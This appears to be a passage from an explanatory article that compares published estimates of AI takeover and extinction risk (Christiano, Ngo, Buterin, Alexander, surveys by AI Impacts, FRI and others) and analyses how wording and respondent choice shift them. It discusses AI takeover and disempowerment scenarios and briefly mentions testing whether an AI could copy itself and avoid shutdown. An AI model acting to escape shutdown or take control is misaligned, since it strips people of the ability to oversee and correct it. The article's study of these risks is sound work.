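Christiano gave new numbers in the autumn of 2026 in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The quotations from the lectures come from *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026).

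| Occasion | Event | Period | Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September 9 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, September 9 | The same | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Lectures, November | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Lectures, November | Misalignment leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | One year | None stated | "Maybe 20 percent" |
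| Interview, November 16 | AIs take over or disempower humanity | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Interview, November 16 | The same | One year | No precautions that slow developers much | "Significantly more" than 10% |

These statements update only the takeover figure from the 2023 breakdown, with no new figures for war, terrorism or a permanent dystopia. They also use calendar periods, whereas the 2023 takeover figure had no deadline, so 15% within three years is a much more urgent forecast than 22% at any time. The September figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. If no takeover happened in the first year, the remaining risk over the next two would be (15 − 4) ÷ (100 − 4), or 11.5%, which is about 5.9% a year, compared with 4% in the first.

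Christiano's one-year figure then rose from 4% to roughly 10% in under ten weeks. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of his reasons, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. The rise is only somewhat larger than the daily variation he described in 2023, with the example of 33% to 66%. In September he had again warned that his numbers did not come from a model capable of precise or stable estimates.

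In the interview he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. For the same fast scenario, he put the chance of a takeover at significantly more than 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these estimates imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year more than 30% of the time. His overall 10% shouldn't be divided by the one third, because it doesn't assume that nobody slows down.

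Several reports conflated these events. Wilkins opens with a 50% chance over "the next year or so", but Christiano's 50% covered three years of development at full speed. If the risk were constant, a 50% chance over three years would be 21% in one. According to Wells's subtitle, AI will "probably" kill most of us. Christiano gave takeover a 50% chance in the fast scenario and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die as a result. Together, these estimates put the chance of mass death within three years below 50%.

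His remark that, for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" probably caused the confusion. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports it without a percentage. A cause of death can be the most likely one without being probable. If cancer would otherwise kill a quarter of the audience, an AI accident with probability p is a more likely cause of death when p > 25% × (1 − p), which means p > 20%. That is still a very high probability, and it covers the rest of each listener's life, not the next three years.

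### Other breakdowns

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano's 2023 post with his own figures. He first set aside 33% for outcomes that wouldn't fit any of his categories. He called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. He gave catastrophic misuse of AI a 10% chance. He then gave 60% to people solving alignment before AI took over the world, and 40% to AI taking over first.

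Ngo's totals follow if the 10% is a share of the remaining 67% and the 60–40 split applies to what is left. Misuse then gets 6.7%, takeover 24% and a fine outcome 36%. Takeover and misuse add up to 31%, his figure for doom. He imagined many humans living reasonably well in about half of the takeovers, so he put the death of everyone at 15% to 20%, or 48% to 65% of his figure for doom. He was much less worried than Christiano about disasters without a takeover, which Christiano had put at 24%. Ngo guessed that their numbers looked so similar mainly because explicit probabilities carry little information on this subject.

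Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he gave extinction by 2050 at least 9%. If the 12% includes those extinctions, they make up at least 75% of it, leaving at most three percentage points for AI catastrophes that happen after 2050 or leave survivors. The reader who had charted Christiano's breakdown thought this share far too high and offered a contrasting pair of numbers, 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of 17%. The two p(doom) figures differ by a factor of five, even though the estimates for extinction by 2050 are close.

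The reader also compared Buterin with Christiano, whose share would be below 43%. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would count toward Christiano's estimate but not Buterin's. If it arrived in 2030 and everyone died in 2045, the deaths would count only toward Buterin's.

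A lower estimate comes from a reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer lists five things that must all go wrong. People build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods fail too (30%), near misses don't make people shut the systems down (40%), and the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%). Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, so the reviewer can multiply them:

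0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The result is sensitive to the middle steps. Someone who put each of those three at 50% would get 9%. The three may well be correlated, because if ordinary training fails badly, alignment is probably hard, and better methods would then be less likely to work. The reviewer separately gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, for a total of roughly 10.6% if the two don't overlap.

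Both the 2.6% and the 8% cover killing *or* disempowering everyone, so nobody can work out how much of either figure is extinction. The reviewer later mislabels the 2.6% as the chance of "extinction from misalignment", and readers who remember only that description will mistake it for an extinction estimate.

Alexander has also published a breakdown, in *My AI Opinions* (2026). It centres on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the safety work that companies now do, he puts the chance that the first AIs past that point will want to at 20%. With only the safety work that normal corporate incentives encourage, he would say 50%, a gap similar to the one between Christiano's 15% and 50%. If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees an additional 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential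 in some other way, such as a regime with abhorrent values, a nuclear war or a bioweapon. The second number applies only to the 80% of futures left over from the first:

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

Extinction makes up at least 45% of this total, assuming that AIs that want to eliminate humanity and can't be stopped do so. The share could be higher because some of the wars and bioweapons might also kill everyone.

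Yet when Alexander gives a single p(doom), he says 20%, less than half the sum of his separate probabilities. The figure matches his first probability, so he may not count the other losses as doom. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, and admits that this ought to lower his p(doom), perhaps to 12%. He keeps it at 20% partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger, but concedes that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. In March 2023 he had said about 33%.

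| Person | Date | Figure closest to extinction | Doom | Extinction as a share of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | April 2023 | 20%, most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | At most 43% within those ten years |
| Ngo | 2023 | 15% to 20%, everyone dies | 31% | 48% to 65% |
| Buterin | Undated | At least 9%, by 2050 | About 12% | At least 75% |
| Christiano's reader | Undated | 10%, by 2050 | 60% | At least 17% |
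| Reviewer of the book | 2025–26 | None | About 10.6% | Unknown |
| Alexander | 2026 | 20%, AIs want to eliminate humanity | 44% | At least 45% |

Christiano and Alexander give nearly the same total, though Alexander's has no deadline. Most of the spread in the last column comes from differences of opinion, but some comes from different definitions, and no one has asked all six people the same two questions.

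### Bensinger's template

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, tried to get people to publish separate probabilities in 2023. He thought arguments about AI on Twitter had become about which tribe people belonged to, and he wanted more concrete claims and probabilities. His "AI Views Snapshots" is a one-page chart of statements, each with a scale from 0% to 100%. People mark their own probability and the range of answers they think a reasonable, informed person could give.

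Many of the statements concern "STEM+ AI", AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents estimate the probability that it will exist by 2035 and by 2100. Assuming somebody builds it, they then estimate the probability that AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years, that they will do so within ten years, and that the first such AI will do so within three months. Other statements cover whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem, whether governments will handle the risk reasonably, whether technical research helps more than policy work, and whether never building such AI would be a tragedy.

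The chart separates beliefs that most breakdowns combine. Someone who sees a 60% chance that AIs will be able to disempower humanity and a 15% chance that they will do it must believe that AIs with the ability would use it 25% of the time. Someone who also sees a 15% chance of disempowerment, but only a 20% chance that AIs will be capable of it, must believe they would use the ability 75% of the time. These two people would presumably want different precautions, though they agree on the overall risk.

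The chart can't be used to work out anyone's extinction share, because it has no line for the probability of extinction, for any number of deaths or for people misusing obedient systems. One statement mentions humanity being wiped out, but it is about whether a universe colonised by AI would be as good as one with humans in it. A respondent pointed out that this statement is ambiguous. If an AI-only future has a 1% chance of being great and a human future has a 40% chance, the AI-only future does at least as well about 60% of the time, because both are usually mediocre.

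The meaning of "disempower" was also unclear. One respondent considered humanity still in power if most governments keep collecting taxes and spending them on things like roads and hospitals, and if at least half of the world's energy serves human purposes. The same respondent thought humanity had never been in power under a stricter definition, which requires people to use their power mainly to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Another asked whether a benevolent AI that took over and created a pleasant world would count as disempowering humanity.

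### Checking a breakdown

A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, and this is the quickest thing to check in a set of separate estimates. On Bensinger's chart, disempowerment within three months can't be more likely than disempowerment within ten years, and AIs can't be more likely to disempower humanity than to be capable of it. Estimates that seem to break this rule often reflect different readings of a definition. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 and a 1% chance by 2100. When a reader objected, Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much by 2100 that no AI would still surpass them. Tang was estimating whether such an AI would exist *in* 2100, while the reader had assumed that one existing at any time before then would count.

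Dividing the probability of a narrower event by that of a broader one can give the wrong share if their deadlines differ. The result is a minimum for the true share if the narrower event has the shorter deadline, as with Buterin's 9% and 12%, and too high if the broader event does. Christiano's 22% for takeover is 48% of his 46%, but only the 46% has a ten-year limit. If one of the 22 percentage points fell after the limit, the correct share would be 21 ÷ 45, or 47%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a forecaster who expected most takeovers to come late. Starting points and assumptions need to match for the same reason.

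The probabilities of separate outcomes add up to the total only if the outcomes don't overlap. If Christiano had given only his 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death, the chance of at least one could have been anything from 22%, if every mass death came from a takeover, to 42%, if none did. He also gave 11% for the overlap, so the chance is 31%. A conditional probability must be multiplied by the probability of its condition before it is added. Simply adding Alexander's 20% and 30% would give 50% instead of 44%.

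Forecasters also differ in whether they give unexpected outcomes a separate probability. Ngo's figures for doom, a fine outcome and the unknown add to 100%, so the probability of doom could be as low as 31% or as high as 64%, depending on how the unknown outcomes turn out. Christiano gives no separate figure for the unknown, so any allowance for it must be included in his 46% for bad outcomes or in the remaining 54%, and readers can't tell how much of it is in each.

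## How survey answers change with the question

Two surveys of AI risk can report different medians because their questions or their respondents differ, and usually both do. Researchers can separate these effects by randomly assigning people in one group to different questions, or by asking the same people more than one question.

### Three wordings assigned at random

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran the largest test of this kind in October 2023. It emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, offered each $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The preprint of the same name, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the mean for each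 wording.

Each respondent saw one of three wordings and estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first wording, the cause was future AI advances. The second narrowed the cause to people being unable to control advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
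|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

None of the wordings separates extinction from disempowerment, so the survey can't show how much of the 5% is extinction. But headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, thinks the extinction share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

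The 100-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 3.9). A small effect is unsurprising, because these respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. For most of them, the dangerous years would therefore fall well within the century.

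A shorter time limit had a larger effect in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an August 2020 survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers. Their mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% with no time limit and 12% within 50 years, and the medians were 10% and 5%. The same people gave both answers, so the difference must come from the time limit rather than the choice of respondents.

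### Why the narrower event got the higher median

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the event in the second wording can't be more probable than the event in the first. Yet the second wording's median was twice as high, and its mean was higher too. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022, when the medians were also 10% for the second wording and 5% for the first, and the means were 20.5% and 15.7%.

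No individual respondent was inconsistent, because nobody saw more than one wording. Perhaps the second group simply happened to contain more worried people. The standard deviations were 23 points for the first wording and 26 for the second, which gives a standard error for the difference between the means of:

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 1.2 points

The actual difference was 3.2 points, more than two and a half times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Taken alone, the 2022 gap of 4.8 points could be due to chance, since only about 150 people answered each wording, but it is in the same direction.

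Rounding explains why the medians look so far apart, but not why the answers rose at all. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and the median is whichever of these the middle person picks. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% with the first wording and 51% with the second, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only a fifth.

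The most likely explanation is that respondents didn't treat the second outcome as a subset of the first. Some may have found the second wording more convincing because it describes how things go wrong. People often judge a detailed story more probable than the general event that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Others may have read the question as a conditional: if people can't control advanced AI, how likely is it to cause extinction or disempowerment? A higher answer to that different question would be coherent. Respondents may also have turned a general level of worry into a number without paying much attention to the wording.

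There is some evidence of carelessness elsewhere in the survey. About 200 respondents gave AI milestones lower probabilities for later deadlines, which cannot be right, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Showing one group both extinction wordings side by side would help decide between the explanations. People who noticed the nesting could correct their answers, and people who had read the second wording as conditional could say so.

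Wording had even larger effects on dates. The 2047 forecast was for every task, while the forecast for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Dates also varied with the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which an all-tasks machine would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Any estimate of the risk of doom by 2050 that is based on such dates will be subject to the same uncertainty.

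Question format may also have affected the risk estimates. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of only 9% when they had to divide 100% among five kinds of future, even though that question required them to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything.

### Criticism of the survey and Grace's reply

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction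 without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question on kinds of future but not to the three extinction wordings, where a respondent who doubts that machines will ever surpass people could give a lower number. Van Erven is right that the wordings don't specify how people would die or lose power. But this omission may not have inflated the answers, since the wording that came closest to naming a mechanism got the highest ones. It is hard to dispute Dietterich's other point, that few respondents can have done a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them for their reasons.

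Grace replied to this and other criticism in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She mainly argued that the result didn't come from worried researchers responding in greater numbers. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the people who left or skipped the question were the least worried. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

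This last result is the strongest part of the reply, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their views on it. It doesn't show what the 85% who never responded think, but Grace has some information about them. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often but gave higher risk estimates. These biases are small and partly cancel out.

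Grace also combines the three wordings. A 5% risk within 100 years, or from loss of control alone, implies an overall risk of at least 5%, so she concludes that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. But by the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control implies an overall risk of at least 10%, and the group that AI Impacts asked about the overall risk gave a median of 5%. The inference is valid for coherent beliefs, but these answers don't seem to reflect them. The survey does show that a typical AI researcher, asked in any of these ways, gives an answer of about 5% or 10%.

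AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the results as "coming soon", but none seem to have appeared since. In 2023, respondents expected it to take another 22 years for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but the mathematical results that led Christiano to raise his estimate came only three years later. Respondents who underestimated the speed of progress by so much might well estimate the risks differently today.

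### Odds instead of percentages

The largest known effect of wording appeared in surveys of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, several of them very small, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

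A 2% chance is one in 50, so the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. No disagreement between groups of experts is nearly as large. The result suggests that many people had no probability in mind and based their answers on how the question was presented. A 2% chance seems low on a scale from 0% to 100%, but would seem absurdly high next to the odds for lightning strikes and future presidents.

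The follow-up changed the format and the examples at the same time. A cleaner test would use four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without the examples. The lower answers are also not clearly better, since few specialists would defend a figure as small as one in 15 million by 2100. That is roughly one in 1.2 billion a year for nuclear war, engineered viruses and every other cause combined.

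AI researchers might be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to their respondents, but expect training in quantitative subjects to limit it. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, whereas one might expect people who have met many examples of rare events to give lower ones. Grace also argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This addresses rounding, but not the possibility that a percentage scale makes people think of larger probabilities in the first place, which only an experiment on researchers could rule out.

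### A longer horizon and a wider set of bad outcomes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they all read background material, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

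*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The event must begin before 2100. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not count.

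Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

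The institute then asked about a much longer period, the next 1,000 years, and a wider set of outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI, whether intentional, accidental or through misuse; a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI; and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

| | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Any of the wider set within 1,000 years |
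|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 20% | 40% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.12% | 30% |
| Difference | 19.9 points | 10 points |
| Concerned ÷ sceptics | 167 | 1.3 |

The concerned group's estimate doubled, while the sceptics' rose 250-fold. Both groups put the chance that AI eventually does terrible harm at roughly one in three, although they had seemed to disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

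Timing explains part of this. The sceptics spread their risk fairly evenly over the 1,000 years, while the concerned group placed most of its risk before 2100. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the share that falls in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be:

1 − 0.7^(77/1,000) = 2.7%

Shortening the period to 2100 would therefore divide the sceptics' figure by 11. Their actual forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that reduced figure. The remaining difference must come from the narrower definition, or from a belief that the risk will be below average for the rest of this century.

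The sceptics probably held both views. They doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, and on that view a collapse in well-being or the loss of half the population is much more likely than extinction. They also expected AI to take far longer to become dominant. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Yet the groups gave similar odds that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The sceptics evidently expected centuries to pass between that point and AI displacing humans.

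The institute changed the period and the outcomes together, so their effects can't be separated using the two totals. A forecast of the wider set of outcomes by 2100 would isolate the effect of the outcomes, and a forecast of existential catastrophe over 1,000 years would isolate the effect of time. The groups may also agree less than their totals suggest, since one could get most of its total from misery and the other from extinction. The 40% and 30% don't represent experts in general, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement. That matters less when comparing one group's answers to two questions, so the project is still the best evidence that people who disagree about doom can be disagreeing partly about when it would happen.

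Short-term events seem unlikely to settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The remaining disagreement had more to do with general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

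Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

### Effects of who answers

People who work on AI risk, or who choose to attend a talk about it, give much higher estimates in surveys than the respondents in the survey of AI researchers. The table lists the main results. "Value lost" means that the overall value of the future is drastically lower than it could have been.

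| Group and date | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Value lost because of too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| The same 44 people | Value lost because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
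| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 50% before, 70% after | 50.5% before, 56.9% after |

For the 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. The events in the two questions overlap, but either can happen without the other. Several respondents thought the second was more likely because researchers might solve the technical problem and companies might then ignore the solution. Others thought the first was more likely because more safety research might also prevent disasters in which AI does exactly what its users want.

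The respondents' comments show how much one person's answer can depend on how they interpret the question. One answered 50% to the second question, using a broad reading that included futures that fall short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, but said a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 15%. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading, because AI disobeying someone with bad intentions can make the future better. A third couldn't tell whether "drastically less" value meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two.

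Bensinger's respondents were more pessimistic than those in the 2020 survey, though both groups came from similar organisations. The 2020 question also covered people misusing AI, which should have made its estimates higher. The difference is partly due to who replied. Five of Bensinger's 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020, and those five had a mean of 80% on the second question. Without them, the overall mean would drop from 40% to about 35%. The mean among the 22 who named another employer was 28%, not far above the 2020 mean of 23%.

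The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. In 2020, respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger let people enter any probability. Some of his respondents may also have known that he considers the risk high.

The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders provides a clearer comparison with AI researchers. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk that February, and the question closely resembled AI Impacts' third wording. Its deadline was 2100 instead of 100 years from 2023, which should have made the leaders' answers slightly lower if both groups held the same beliefs. Instead, the leaders' median was 25%, five times the researchers' 5%. The wording can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from who was surveyed, though AI also advanced a great deal between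 the two surveys.

People who think AI will probably kill or disempower everyone have a strong reason to work on preventing it, so a summit like this attracts them. One reader also complained that the organisers chose invitees partly for sharing a particular set of views. The published results cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The 25% figure therefore describes opinion among the attendees fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what experts as a whole believe.

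Even this small group disagreed about what the question meant. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the risk was permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third thought that giving up control would probably end in extinction anyway. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and some of that spread must come from differences in how they defined the outcome.

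The highest numbers come from the audience study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

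Kestin and Soares' question copied AI Impacts' first wording but added the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Such an assumption can change estimates a lot, as it does in Christiano's estimates of takeover. They also replaced free answers with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%" and four were above 40%, so the scale may have raised the answers. Their audience was self-selected and answered more than two years after the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these differences, but their data can't show how much each contributed to the gap between the audience's initial 50% and the researchers' 5%.

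The change during the evening is easier to interpret because the people and the question stayed the same. The median rose by 20 points, but mostly because people answered in ranges. The middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, while 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by 6.4 points.

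Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The event lasted about an hour and moved the mean estimate twice as far as the 3.2-point difference between answers to AI Impacts' first two wordings.

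## Probabilities for good and middling futures

Subtracting a p(doom) from 100% gives the probability of avoiding doom, which can be much higher than the probability of a good future. Christiano, for example, gave a 46% probability that humanity will irreversibly damage its prospects within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. The other 54% covers every future in which that doesn't happen. Some of these futures may be wonderful. In others, a war kills a third of humanity before the survivors rebuild, most people get poorer for a generation, or a dictator does irreversible damage in the eleventh year. Christiano didn't say how the 54% divides among them.

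When doom is defined more narrowly, the remaining probability covers an even wider mix of outcomes. Christiano gives 20% to mass death, for example, and the other 80% includes 26 percentage points for futures he considers irreversibly damaged.

### A survey question with five outcomes

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also covered the whole range of outcomes. AI researchers were told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five kinds of future. The table shows the 2,704 responses.

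| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

If only the last row counts as doom, the mean p(doom) was 9%. The other 91% was made up of 52 points for good outcomes, 21 for neutral ones and 18 for outcomes that are bad on balance. Treating the 91% as the chance of a good future would overstate that chance by 39 points.

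The means add to 100% because each respondent's answers do, but the medians add to only 75%. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority gave it very high probabilities.

People with the same p(doom) can assign quite different probabilities to other outcomes. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for "extremely bad" both among respondents who had studied in Asia and among those who had studied in North America. But the Asian group's medians were 15% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", while the North American group's were 10% and 15%. Respondents favour round numbers, so the true differences may be smaller.

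Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave a nonzero probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists, or a third of all respondents, still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

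AI Impacts concludes that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together. That is true at a low threshold, but the same figures imply that about 78% of the people who weren't optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of the optimists. At a 10% threshold, the overlap must shrink to at most 38% of respondents, because only 38% gave an extremely bad outcome that much probability.

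It is unclear whether people who have thought more about the subject are more hopeful, because the preprint's tables conflict. In one table, 71% of this group gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, which would put their median above 10%, but another table lists their median as 5%. The tables also conflict about extremely good outcomes. Finding out which is right would require checking the published responses.

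Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" in the five-way question fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment barely changed.

The categories are loosely defined. The survey's example of an extremely good outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is much less extreme than human extinction. The survey also doesn't specify whether to compare the future with today, with a world without such machines or with the best that humanity could have achieved. A comfortable life under permanent AI control could be "on balance good" compared with today but "extremely bad" compared with the best that humanity could have achieved.

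### Five worlds and Silver's chart

Describing whole scenarios is another way to cover the range. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, distinguish futures by whether AI progress stalls, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and whether the result is good or bad for people:

- In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, perhaps because costs rise too quickly. AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but disappointing.
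- In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution did but remains a tool, and it greatly reduces poverty.
- AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite gets rich, and rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.
- In Singularia, AIs that improve themselves without human help treat people as benevolent gods would, and provide unlimited abundance.
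- In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to humans, who die out.

Aaronson and Barak deliberately assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks forecasters which one will describe the world in 2050. In August 2025, the 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which left 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse, the extinction scenario, together. They therefore gave at least a 74.5% chance to avoiding extinction, but only 48.2% to the two clearly good worlds, Futurama and Singularia.

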